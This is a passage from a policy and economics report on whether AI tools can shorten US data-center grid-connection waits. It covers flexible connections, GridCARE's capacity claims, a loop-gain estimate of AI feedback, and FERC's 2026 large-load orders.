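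Size is the biggest gap in the evidence. A 500-megawatt data center uses about 3,800 times as much power as the London cluster. It also has to coordinate its cooling with its chips, and it may run one large training job instead of dozens of small ones, which leaves fewer low-priority jobs to pause. Mistakes would also matter more. Bashir and colleagues describe how a line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024 caused about 1,500 megawatts of data center demand to disconnect within seconds. A drop that sudden can destabilize the grid, so a large site has to lower its power smoothly as well as quickly.

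Aurora, a nearly 100-megawatt data center in Virginia, should be a much better test. As of March 2026, Emerald AI and its partners still planned it for that year.

How easily a data center can cut its demand also depends on the kind of work it does. Answering users is harder to delay than training. Norris and colleagues cite EPRI figures that put it at about 60 percent of a model's energy use, while Bashir and colleagues think the share is still below half but expect it to grow. If it does, moving requests between regions will become more important than pausing jobs.

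### GridCARE's claim of 300 gigawatts

GridCARE, a California company, works on finding the hours when the grid is full. In July 2026 its chief executive, Amit Narayan, said on a podcast that its software could free up about 300 gigawatts of capacity on existing US transmission lines within three to five years. TechRadar's *AI-powered software could recover 300GW of hidden capacity* reports that the figure is based on simulations and that no independent test has confirmed it.

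The company says it uses generative AI models to evaluate quadrillions of grid conditions and pick out the rare ones that would overload a line. It then looks for ways to prevent those overloads, such as using batteries or having customers cut their demand. Just 50 lines that can each be in or out of service give more than a quadrillion combinations, so the number of simulations is not impressive in itself. The results depend on whether each line is modeled correctly and whether the batteries and flexible customers exist. Some of the "hidden" capacity would therefore require new equipment.

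The claim also looks high compared with the Duke estimate. Even with cuts in 1,848 hours a year and no transmission limits, Norris and colleagues found room for only 215 gigawatts. Reaching 300 would take still more cuts, or many new batteries and power plants. Four months earlier, Narayan and Mohinani (2026) wrote in *AI doesn't need more power, it needs a smarter grid* that a 1 percent improvement in flexibility could unlock 100 gigawatts. The 100 and 300 gigawatt figures may rest on different assumptions, but 100 is much closer to the published research.

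GridCARE's results so far are far smaller. Portland General Electric and GridCARE (2025) announced that their first joint project, in Hillsboro, Oregon, would make more than 80 megawatts available to data centers in 2026, and more than 400 in total by 2029. The utility must still supply its customers if the forecast is wrong, so its agreement is meaningful evidence for the 80 megawatts, though that is less than 0.03 percent of 300 gigawatts.

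A second partnership, with National Grid in New York, might cut some waits from several years to as little as 6 to 12 months. Utility Dive notes that the March 2026 announcement named no customers. National Grid has also invested in GridCARE, according to FEV's *Investment Insights*, so the utility is not an independent judge of GridCARE's software.

### The most direct form of the loop

GridCARE's software serves the data center's own connection, while automation at MISO and PJM helps data centers only indirectly, through power plants. GridCARE describes its business in almost the same terms as the suspected loop, saying "We use AI to deploy AI faster" in North American Clean Energy's *GridCARE and National Grid Collaborate to Unlock Grid Capacity for Infrastructure*. The 80 megawatts in Hillsboro would power about 35,000 Blackwell chips, at 2.26 kilowatts each.

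Better AI may still do little to speed up connections. Conductor learns how much power different jobs use, but much of its work is ordinary scheduling. The largest gain comes from a contract that lets the utility connect a customer before the upgrades are finished, and a data center with enough batteries could sign the same contract without any AI. GridCARE's forecasts depend more on AI, though the company has not published a comparison with conventional grid models.

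There seems to be no public count of flexible data center connections. Hillsboro is the clearest case of a utility crediting AI software with making room for data centers, but the announcement gave capacity that would become available, not data centers already running. None of the field trials involved a site that had connected sooner because it promised to cut its computing. Brancucci and colleagues list utilities in California, New York and Illinois that already use flexible connections for power plants or large customers, but do not say how many of these connections serve AI data centers. In Texas, computing facilities with more than 750 megawatts of load had registered by 2023 to adjust their demand on ERCOT's instructions, though most of that load was probably cryptocurrency mining rather than AI.

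The main obstacle is that most utilities' standard terms for large customers don't include non-firm service, although federal regulators have begun to require it in some regions. Emergency cuts like those in Texas are not a substitute, because customers must accept them without getting a faster connection in return. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, June 2026) reported that data centers and utilities were starting to negotiate faster connections in exchange for flexible demand, but still lacked common operating guidelines. These connections could become much more common from 2027 through PJM's proposed service for large loads that limit their use of the grid and ERCOT's offer of more or earlier power to large loads that accept cuts.

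## How large the feedback loop is

The loop from better AI to faster grid connections and back to better AI is probably weak. On a rough central estimate, a 10 percent rise in AI compute would improve AI enough to speed up grid studies and add another 0.05 percent to compute. Extreme assumptions raise that to 5 percent, which is still too little for the loop to sustain itself. One trip around the loop also takes more than six years, while AI changes greatly within months. The loop would be much stronger if AI sped up construction as well as paperwork and studies, but no case so far shows AI doing that.

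### Speeding up one stage out of several

Suppose a power plant needs 6.5 years from application to operation, with 2.5 years for review and study and 4 for permits, equipment and construction. If AI made the review and study ten times faster, they would take 0.25 years. The total would fall to 4.25 years, so the whole path would be 1.53 times as fast. Even instant studies would raise that only to 1.63. For stages that follow one another, the formula is:

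**New total = old total − length of the stage × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up of the stage)**

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The table repeats the calculation with real durations, again assuming that every step before the interconnection agreement takes a tenth of the time.

| Source of the durations | Before agreement | After agreement | New total | Speed-up |
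|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 30 months | 48 months | 51 months | 1.53 |
| Medians from Rand and colleagues | 30 months | 35 months | 38 months | 1.71 |
| Plants finished in early 2026, from Interconnection.fyi | 23 months | 35 months | 37 months | 1.55 |
| California solar farms finished in 2022 | 30 months | 60 months | 63 months | 1.43 |
| Medians for 2023 from Works in Progress | 34 months | 21 months | 24 months | 2.27 |

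The speed-up of 2.27 is probably too high. It is based on taking the total wait for plants finished around 2023 and subtracting the wait for agreements signed that year. Those plants had signed their own agreements earlier, when studies were generally quicker, so more of their wait must have come after signing. A speed-up of 1.4 to 1.7 is more realistic.

California's solar farms would gain the least because they took more than five years on average to start operating after signing the agreement. Rand and colleagues attribute such delays largely to factors outside the connection process. The table's California row uses the national median for the time before the agreement.

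This limit has hardly changed in 20 years, because both parts of the wait have roughly tripled. Advanced Energy United (2026) reports a median total wait of 20 months in 2005 and 60 in 2025. The median wait after the agreement rose from 11 months for plants built in 2007 to 35 for those built in 2024. Instant studies would have made the whole process about 1.8 times as fast in the mid-2000s and would make it about 1.7 times as fast now.

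Studies also take up only part of the time before the agreement. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) covers the first group of projects in its reformed process. The system impact studies averaged 120 days in the first phase, 183 in the second and 152 in the third, or 15 months in all. But 23 months passed between the start of the first phase in January 2024 and the agreements in December 2025. Developers' decisions and contract talks probably account for much of the other eight months. If the studies became ten times faster and nothing else changed, including the 35 months of construction, the total would fall from 58 months to about 45, a 1.3-fold speed-up.

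Some stages overlap, which reduces the gain further. PJM's facilities studies averaged 136 days in the second phase and 152 in the third. They must have overlapped with the system impact studies, because all five study averages add up to 743 days and only 699 days passed. In the third phase both kinds of study averaged 152 days, so speeding up just one would have saved nothing. Permits can also limit the gain. If a permit takes three years and the study runs at the same time, finishing the study early leaves the developer waiting for the permit.

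### Comparing the cases

The earlier cases differ greatly in how much of the wait they could remove. These figures assume the tool works as hoped and nothing else causes a delay.

| Case | Stage it shortens | Possible saving | Speed-up of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's AI review of applications | Paperwork checks | 3 of 60 months | 1.05 |
| PermitAI | Drafting reviews and sorting comments | 2.5 to 6 of 60 months | 1.04 to 1.11 |
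| MISO's automated studies | First study phase | 24 of 83 months | 1.4 |
| Flexible data center connections | Waiting for grid upgrades | 3 to 5 of 5 to 7 years | 2.5 to 3.5 |

MISO's 83 months consist of roughly four years of studies for its 2022 cycle and 35 months of construction. The saving is mostly theoretical so far, because the later study phases have continued to fall behind schedule.

Flexible connections save the most time and depend least on AI, since a data center can use one if it has enough ordinary batteries. Improvements that rely mainly on AI, such as faster reading of applications, shorten the whole connection process by a few percent.

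### A one-time gain

Cutting the wait moves a data center's start date forward, but it does not necessarily make compute grow faster afterward. Suppose the power that AI developers want grows at a steady rate *r*, and connected power follows *L* years behind. Connected power at time *t* is then:

**P(t) = P₀ × e^(r(t − L))**

If the wait becomes *d* years shorter, connected power at every later date is e^(rd) times what it would have been, but it still grows at rate *r*. On a graph, the whole curve moves *d* years to the left.

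In the first example, making studies ten times faster saved 2.25 years. With *r* at 0.3, which equals growth of about 35 percent a year, that saving would produce a large one-time gain in connected power, multiplying it by e^0.675, or 1.96.

| Growth in power demand | Wait cut by 3 months | Wait cut by 1 year | Wait cut by 2.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% a year | 1.03 times | 1.13 times | 1.32 times |
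| 24% a year | 1.06 times | 1.24 times | 1.63 times |
| 35% a year | 1.08 times | 1.35 times | 1.96 times |
| 50% a year | 1.11 times | 1.50 times | 2.49 times |

The 13 percent figure is the low end of the growth Chen and colleagues project for six large technology companies. The IEA's projections imply about 24 percent for AI-focused data centers through 2030, and their electricity use grew 50 percent in 2025. A shorter wait is worth much more if the recent pace continues than if growth slows to the projected rates.

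Production of chips and equipment would also have to keep pace with the new grid connections. The IEA's projections imply 77 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2030. Multiplying that by 1.96 would require another 74 gigawatts of AI servers, about three years of production at the maximum rate memory supply allows. Without those servers, many of the new connections would go unused.

A one-time cut in the wait for a grid connection can raise growth for several years. If the wait fell by 2.25 years over a five-year period, connected power would grow about 54 percent a year during that period instead of 35 percent (a continuous rate of 0.435 instead of 0.3). Growth would then return to 35 percent. Anyone who measured it only during those five years might conclude that AI had permanently raised the growth rate.

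The formula assumes that developers apply for a connection only when they need the power. A company that knew in 2026 how much power it would need in 2032 could apply six years ahead, and the wait would do it little harm. Some of the speculative requests in Texas are attempts to apply early in this way. A shorter wait is most valuable when demand is hard to predict, because it lets developers get better information before they commit to a site.

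### When growth itself changes

Faster studies can raise growth when engineers can study only a fixed number of projects a year. In a hypothetical region with 50 gigawatts of data centers, developers want to add 15 gigawatts a year, but engineers can study only 5 and construction crews can build only 8. The region adds 5 gigawatts in the first year, or 10 percent.

Doubling study capacity to 10 gigawatts raises yearly additions to only 8 gigawatts, because construction becomes the limit. Growth rises to 16 percent in the first year, but after five years the region has 90 gigawatts, and adding 8 more is 9 percent growth. Growth would stay high only if study and construction capacity both kept expanding.

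Texas came close to this situation when new large-load requests overwhelmed ERCOT's old study process. More study capacity there could raise the number of data centers connected each year if enough of the requests are real and utilities can build the lines.

Nationwide, construction seems to limit new power plants more than connection studies do. According to the American Public Power Association, 536 gigawatts of active projects already had a draft or signed agreement at the end of 2025, and four grid operators signed record amounts that year. If about 40 percent of that capacity drops out, in line with past withdrawals after signing, developers will still have about 320 gigawatts to build, or nine times the wind and solar capacity the United States installed in 2024. Gas plants and batteries would add to the yearly pace, but the work would still take years. Studying more projects would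 mostly lengthen that backlog.

### Estimating the loop gain

Loop gain is the share of an initial speed-up in compute growth that returns as further speed-up through better AI. It is the product of four elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another:

**Loop gain = (study time → power) × (power → compute) × (compute → AI ability) × (AI ability → study time)**

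If the gain is 0.5, a 10 percent increase in compute leads to a further 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, for a total of 20 percent. A gain of *G* below 1 multiplies the original increase by 1 ÷ (1 − *G*). At a gain of 1 or more, each increase is at least as large as the one before it, and the increases continue until something else limits them.

Nobody has measured these elasticities for grid connections, so every number in this table is a guess, though evidence from the earlier cases narrows the range for some of them. The first elasticity is the percentage gain for each 1 percent cut in study time, and the last is the percentage cut for each 1 percent gain in ability.

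| Elasticity | Low guess | Central guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study time to power | 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Power to compute | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Compute to AI ability | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI ability to study time | 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| **Loop gain** | **0.00002** | **0.005** | **0.5** |

**Study time to power.** If studies take *S* years, cutting that time by 1 percent saves 0.01 × *S* years and raises connected power by about *r* × *S* percent, where *r* is the continuous annual growth rate of connected power. This applies only where the studies determine the starting date. The central guess assumes one year of studies, growth of 31 percent a year (*r* = 0.27), and that studies hold up 40 percent of new capacity. The high guess assumes 2.5 years, 50 percent growth and a 75 percent share. The low guess assumes six months, 13 percent growth and a 25 percent share.

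**Power to compute.** One percent more power supports up to 1 percent more compute if chips are sitting idle for lack of power. While memory is scarce, the effect on the world's total compute is much smaller.

**Compute to AI ability.** Ability has no natural unit, but the choice of unit does not affect the answer, because the next elasticity uses the same one. A convenient unit is effective compute, which is the number of calculations multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect the economy, uses this measure. One percent more compute directly gives 1 percent more effective compute, and might give 2 percent more if the additional experiments also made the software 1 percent more efficient.

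The low guess covers extra compute that goes to running models instead of training them. Epoch AI estimates that using 10 to 100 times as much compute to run a model can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, up to a limit. At the less favorable end, it takes 100 times as much compute for running the model to match 10 times as much for training, which gives an elasticity of 0.5.

**Effect of AI ability on study time.** This is the least certain of the four. If effective compute grew 1,000-fold, studies would take 10 percent less time in the low guess, 50 percent less in the central guess, and 90 percent less in the high guess. MISO's faster studies provide little evidence for these guesses because its software does not use machine learning. PJM does use an AI tool but has not published how much time it saves.

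The central estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If all four central guesses were half the true values, the gain would be 16 times as large, but still only 0.08. The gain would have to be 200 times the central estimate to reach 1.

The high estimate depends on assumptions that are unlikely to all be true at once. AI power demand would have to grow 50 percent a year without running into a chip shortage, and most data centers would have to be waiting for studies rather than for lines or power plants. Even then, the loop would weaken as studies got shorter. Once they took three months instead of 2.5 years, another 1 percent cut would save a tenth as much time, and the loop's gain would fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

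### How slowly the loop turns

PJM began using its AI tool a year after announcing it. A plant that benefits from such a tool might then spend two years in studies and three in construction. Installing the chips and training a model could take another six months. One cycle of the loop would therefore take about six and a half years.

AI is progressing far more quickly. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long a skilled person would take. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models.

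| Step | Time | Growth in task length at METR's pace |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's check of its first group of applications | 98 days | 1.9 times |
| From announcement to first use of PJM's AI tool | 1 year | 10 times |
| Building a data center with a flexible connection | 2 years | 100 times |
| One trip around the loop | 6.5 years | 3 million times |

The last figure shows that the AI tools in use when a project applies will be long out of date when its power arrives. It is not a forecast, because it would mean going from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a person tens of thousands of years, and no trend is likely to continue that far.

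The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so a plausible range is about 3.2 to 4 months. The task lengths were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the trend.

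However, a tenfold increase in task length adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth in the length of tasks AI could complete overstates how much its ability improved, but the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to a straight line for longer tasks.

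Tests may also poorly reflect ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated lengths of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's pace, a 33-fold gap amounts to about 18 months of progress. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation.

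This objection matters for grid work, which is more like ordinary office work than a test with a checkable answer because it involves incomplete data and several organizations. But even if the length of tasks AI can usefully do doubled only once a year, it would grow about 90-fold during one cycle of the feedback loop.

AI developers also have a faster loop, in which AI helps them write software and run experiments. Researchers can use a better model within days, without a new substation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research was probably the main reason. Outsiders can't check the estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,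 saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The two loops can also affect each other. If AI improves the software, developers can get more from the chips they already have, so a late grid connection does less harm. But better AI can also bring in more customers and raise the demand for power, in which case the fast software loop would make the wait for the grid more harmful without shortening it.

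### Published models of AI feedback

Most published models of AI feedback examine software, the whole economy or physical production. They treat energy in very different ways, and a long wait for a grid connection would change the results of some much more than others.

**Software.** 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains the condition for a loop that needs no new hardware or power. Suppose research effort on AI algorithms doubles while the number of chips stays the same. If the algorithms become at least twice as good, developers can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the process can repeat. Past research suggests the improvement has a good chance of being large enough to sustain this, but it could be too small. The main weakness of this reasoning here is that experiments also use compute, so a shortage of connected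 chips could slow the loop later.

**The economy.** *GATE* follows investment into chips and research, then into automation, higher output and further investment. Hardware and software both improve through research, and each follows an equation of the same form:

**Growth in efficiency = θ × (current efficiency)^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ**

Here θ sets the overall productivity of research. If φ is positive, each improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ determines how much more progress a larger budget buys. If the budget grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows at λ/φ times the budget's growth rate. For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.4, and spending grows 10 percent a year, efficiency eventually grows about 8 percent a year.

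*GATE* includes several limits on the growth of compute. It represents supply chain bottlenecks by making costs rise more than proportionally when companies try to expand quickly. Hardware wears out or becomes obsolete, and the heat from computing eventually limits the total amount of compute. The model also allows for limits on energy.

Rising costs differ from a wait because a company can pay more to get scarce chips sooner, but in most regions it can't pay to skip a five-year queue. The basic version of *GATE* also has a single planner who knows the future and invests at the best possible time, so it could apply for every connection years in advance. Real developers don't know how much power they will need in 2032, so *GATE* probably understates both the harm from slow connections and the benefit of speeding them up.

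**Physical production.** In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar examine a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Both work with Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI. They call the essay a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical growth will start later than rapid progress in software and be slower. It suggests that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. The physical loop also has a longer delay than the software loop, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system right away, while manufacturers would need years to produce millions of humanoid robots even with a perfect design. Complex factories also take longer to build than AI systems take to train. The same reasoning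 applies to substations and power plants.

Once it begins, though, the physical loop might be stronger. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is better in physical industry than in software. They also consider the possibility of output doubling every week and how natural resources could limit growth.

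AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a less extreme estimate by another method. It uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate that physical output could double about once a year if AI and robots did all the work. The tables include purchases of electricity and construction, which makes the estimate more concrete than a general argument about robots. But they record yearly purchases, so they don't show how long a customer waits for a permit or a power line.

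In an economy that doubled every year, if power arrived 6.5 years after the demand for it, connected power would be only about one-ninetieth of what customers wanted. Cutting the wait to 4.25 years would raise that to about one-nineteenth. The economy could therefore grow that fast only if construction and approval also became far quicker, or if the new factories produced their own power.

### The case for a much stronger loop

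The low estimate of loop gain holds only if AI helps with nothing but grid connection studies. AI could also direct construction, design equipment and bring in the money that pays for power. If it did all three, it would affect most of the wait that it can't affect now.

**Construction** offers the most time to save, and the first improvements might not need robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect an early phase in which AI directs human workers, such as by planning jobs and guiding less-trained people. In the version on the LessWrong (Curated & Popular) podcast, they argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the 6.5-year example, making studies ten times faster and only halving the other stages would reduce the total to 2.25 years, a speed-up of 2.9 instead of the 1.53 from faster studies alone. Construction robots could reduce the total further.

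AI might also shorten the wait for equipment by designing transformers that need fewer scarce materials or that factories can produce more quickly. If a 2.5-year wait for a transformer delayed the whole project, halving that wait would save 15 months. Combined with ten-times-faster studies, this would cut the 6.5 years to 3. Manufacturers would still need time to test new designs, persuade utilities to accept them and change their factories.

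**Money** may be the strongest channel because it already works. Data centers typically earn $8 million per megawatt a year, so a 1-gigawatt site brings in $8 billion. That would cover the $40 billion to $50 billion cost of an AI data center in five to six years, before running costs. Better AI can increase this revenue, which developers can spend on batteries, generators and new power plants. Developers can rarely pay for a faster study today, but Works in Progress proposes letting companies with valuable projects do so by auctioning places in a fast-track group.

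More investment can also raise the growth rate, *r*, while a shorter wait mainly gives a one-time gain. If AI revenue raised *r* from 0.3 to 0.4, it would take a little under seven years for the extra compute to exceed the gain from cutting the wait by 2.25 years. But chips, memory and lenders limit this effect too, and much of the money would go into AI whether or not AI tools helped with grid connections.

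The loop-gain formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of AI-assisted construction. If AI could shorten the whole 6.5-year wait, half of new capacity depended on it, and *r* were 0.3, the first elasticity would be about 1. With the other central guesses unchanged, the loop gain would be 0.05, ten times the earlier estimate. The high guesses give a gain of about 1.3, enough for the loop to sustain itself for a while. This would require AI to make every stage from permits to power lines ten times faster, along with plentiful chips and growth of 50 percent a year. Once the wait had fallen to about eight months, the gain would drop to 0.13.

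Because the loop is slow, AI might improve enough to help with construction by the time a plant reaches that stage. A plant that applies for a grid connection in 2026 may not begin construction until 2029, when its builders will have much better AI than the engineers who studied its application had. Estimates based on 2026 tools could therefore be too low for the later stages.

Many of the delays come from local opposition, utilities' incentives and factories' full order books, which better planning would not change. AI has become much more capable since 2022, yet the median time from agreement to operation had reached 35 months by 2024. Plants finished that year could hardly have benefited from the latest models, so the figures for 2027 and 2028 will be a better test. If AI is beginning to speed up construction, the median time should fall even in regions that have not changed their rules.

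## Conditions that governments already attach to data center connections

Governments already attach conditions to grid connections. Depending on its location, a new data center may have to supply its own generation, install equipment that limits its demand, pay for lines it ends up not using, or stay connected through brief faults on the grid. These rules protect reliability, hold down other customers' costs or reduce emissions, and none of them depends on which AI models a company trains. The US federal rules are unfinished, partly because states control much of what a data center needs.

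### The Energy Secretary's directive

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to consider a national rule for connecting large loads. The proposal would have covered customers above 20 megawatts and given them standard procedures and contracts, as FERC had already done for power plants. It would also have let developers request a joint study of a data center and a nearby plant.

In June 2026, FERC issued a separate order to each of the six regional grid operators it regulates instead of writing a national rule. According to the law firm Linklaters, FERC's chairman said this would be faster. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, think it also makes the orders harder for states to challenge in court. The six regions serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand. The orders do not cover Texas or utilities outside the six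 regions, including those in much of the Southeast.

### Data centers beside power plants

FERC had already started with PJM, where some developers wanted to build data centers next to power plants and draw power from them directly. When the plant breaks down, such a data center must either draw power from the grid or shut down too. On December 18, 2025, FERC found that PJM's lack of clear rules for these arrangements had led to unequal treatment, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025). FERC ordered PJM to add three kinds of service to its tariff, the published document that sets a grid operator's rates and rules.

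| Service | What the customer gets | When PJM can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Interim | Non-firm power until the upgrades are finished, then ordinary firm service | Before firm customers |
| Firm contract demand | Power from the grid up to a fixed limit | On similar terms to other firm customers |
| Non-firm contract demand | Any amount the customer reserves, including zero | Before firm customers |

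A 500-megawatt data center beside a power plant could buy 100 megawatts of firm contract demand, enough for work that cannot stop. If the plant failed while the grid had no spare capacity, the data center would have to cut its use to 100 megawatts or run the rest on its own backup power.

FERC specified many of the conditions in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). The customer must install controls, approved by PJM and the transmission owner, that hold its demand to the agreed limit. It must also supply metering and operating data so that PJM can monitor its power use. A customer that chooses firm contract demand cannot switch to non-firm contract demand for five years.

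A customer that exceeds its limit pays a penalty at twice the rate for firm contract demand. Suppose firm contract demand costs $70,000 a year per megawatt, or about $8 an hour. Exceeding the limit by 200 megawatts for an hour would then cost about $3,200. At the typical revenue of $8 million a year per megawatt, the data center would earn about $183,000 from those 200 megawatts in the same hour. Penalties rise for repeated violations, but a small fine will not stop a data center from ignoring its limit. FERC concluded that penalties alone might not be enough, so it also requires the controls.

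The stronger threat is losing the service. PJM wanted to end it after one failure to follow orders to cut demand or one malfunction of the controls, but FERC told PJM to end it after a second failure or malfunction. The data center could then get ordinary firm service only after the utility finished any necessary upgrades, which could take years.

PJM proposed to start the three services on June 1, 2029, because it has to change its markets and software first. FERC urged PJM to consider an earlier date. If the 2029 date stands, developers in PJM's region will wait longer for flexible connections than they might expect from the one-year studies in its Fast Energization plan.

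### The five issues in the June 2026 orders

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. The definition counts a single site as one customer even if it has several connection points, so a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting a campus's demand among small connections.

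FERC listed five issues for the operators to address:

1. **Applications and studies.** FERC wants clear procedures and a look at technologies that get more out of existing lines. Wilson and Li report that it suggested studies of 60 to 90 days, with deposits that grow as a project advances.
2. **Costs.** Operators should publish the cost of upgrades for large loads and keep those costs from shifting to other transmission customers.
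3. **Data centers beside power plants, and on-site generation.** Operators need rules for when these customers are using the grid and what they pay. PJM's case is separate.
4. **Flexible service.** Customers willing to limit their use of the grid should have services that reflect this.
5. **Power plants that serve nearby large loads.** Operators should have a way to study these plants that takes account of the load, for example when it is no more than two substations away.

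For the second issue, FERC suggested a standard contract in which the customer commits to a minimum payment. In the earlier example of underused lines, other customers or shareholders had to pay $39 million of the $60 million yearly cost. If the data center developers had committed to paying at least 80 percent of that cost, the others would have had to pay $12 million.

Consumer advocates from five states objected that the PJM order did not settle who pays for network upgrades, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). The Energy Department later pressed PJM on a related point. It argued in an October filing that continuously tracking whether a project starts, shrinks, is delayed or is canceled would help assign the cost of new generation to the right customers, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large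 load costs* (Howland, 2026). Such tracking would also give a grid operator an unusually current record of which data centers were being built.

### Why the August replies came in November

FERC gave the operators until August 17 to defend their rules or say how they would fix them. PJM asked for 90 more days to work out a proposal with its members, and FERC (2026) agreed, moving the deadline to November 16. Grid operators in New York and New England also asked for more time. New England's planned filing included its own definition of a large load, a standard service agreement and a cost recovery contract.

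According to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026), five operators had filed reforms by November 19. FERC must now decide whether to accept them. David LaCerte, one of FERC's five commissioners, warned in June that it would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act. He called this "a statement of duty" and not a threat, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

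It is too early to see any effect on investment. FERC told the operators not to change existing agreements and to give developers time to finish agreements that were nearly complete. Data center capacity in MISO's region had grown 43 percent a year since 2020 under rules that MISO considered inconsistent, so developers can build without a standard process. Clearer rules would probably matter most to developers who have not yet chosen a site.

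### Where federal authority ends

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and leaves retail sales to the states. A data center uses the interstate grid but usually buys its power at retail, so both FERC and the states can claim a role in regulating its connection.

| FERC claims authority over | States keep authority over |
|---|---|
| Rates and terms of transmission service for large loads | Rates and terms of retail sales |
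| Studies of whether the transmission grid can serve them | Which companies may serve retail customers |
| Network upgrades and their effect on transmission rates | Siting of data centers and power plants |

Wright argued for federal control on the grounds that a large load affects the grid much as a power plant does, and FERC has regulated power plant connections for decades. Large loads also affect wholesale prices, which FERC regulates. The argument for state control is that data centers, like factories and refineries, have long been retail customers. If FERC could set the terms for a data center because it affects the grid, the same argument might apply to almost any big customer. In June, FERC claimed authority over the transmission part and said it was leaving retail sales and siting alone.

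PJM proposed to connect new data centers that did not bring new power plants, as long as it could cut their power first during a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC found the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. The commissioners wrote that federal law leaves "any retail sale" to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). FERC kept only two small parts of the plan, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). About ten days before the rejection, FERC had also frozen PJM's emergency power auction for data centers.

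The decision can be reconciled with FERC's support for non-firm service because PJM's rejected plan worked differently. Under the December order, a customer chooses a cheaper or faster transmission service and accepts limits in return. Under PJM's plan, a customer would have faced cuts because it had not brought enough generation, which is closer to deciding who gets to buy electricity.

In November 2025, PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse to connect large loads it could not serve reliably. The monitor had also proposed a queue in which data centers would wait until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them. RTO Insider reports that FERC denied the complaint. PJM can make a customer wait for upgrades and can end a flexible service that the customer abuses, but it has no general power to turn data centers away. A state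 could do more through its control of siting and retail service.

### Staying connected through grid faults

When lightning strikes a power line, voltage across a wide area can dip for a fraction of a second until circuit breakers isolate the damage. Data centers respond to the dip by switching to batteries and then generators to protect their computers. If many do so at once, the grid suddenly has far more power than customers are using, which pushes up voltage and frequency and can cause power plants to disconnect.

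On July 22, 2026, nearly 3.9 gigawatts of data centers in PJM's region switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) calls it the largest such event in PJM's history. The event was about 2.6 times the size of the 2024 one in Northern Virginia. PJM's operators handled it safely, but it affected voltage, frequency and power flows across the eastern grid.

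PJM serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing loads and expects to add up to 30 more by 2030. If the same share of the combined 40 gigawatts switched over at once, the grid would lose about 16 gigawatts of demand, or a tenth of PJM's summer peak.

On November 16 PJM asked FERC to approve "ride-through" rules, which define the dips in voltage and changes in frequency that a data center must withstand without disconnecting. The rules would apply from January 16, 2027, to computing loads of 50 megawatts or more. A new data center would have to show that it complies before it could connect and operate, while existing ones would have a year to do so. PJM also plans to limit how fast these customers can raise or lower their demand.

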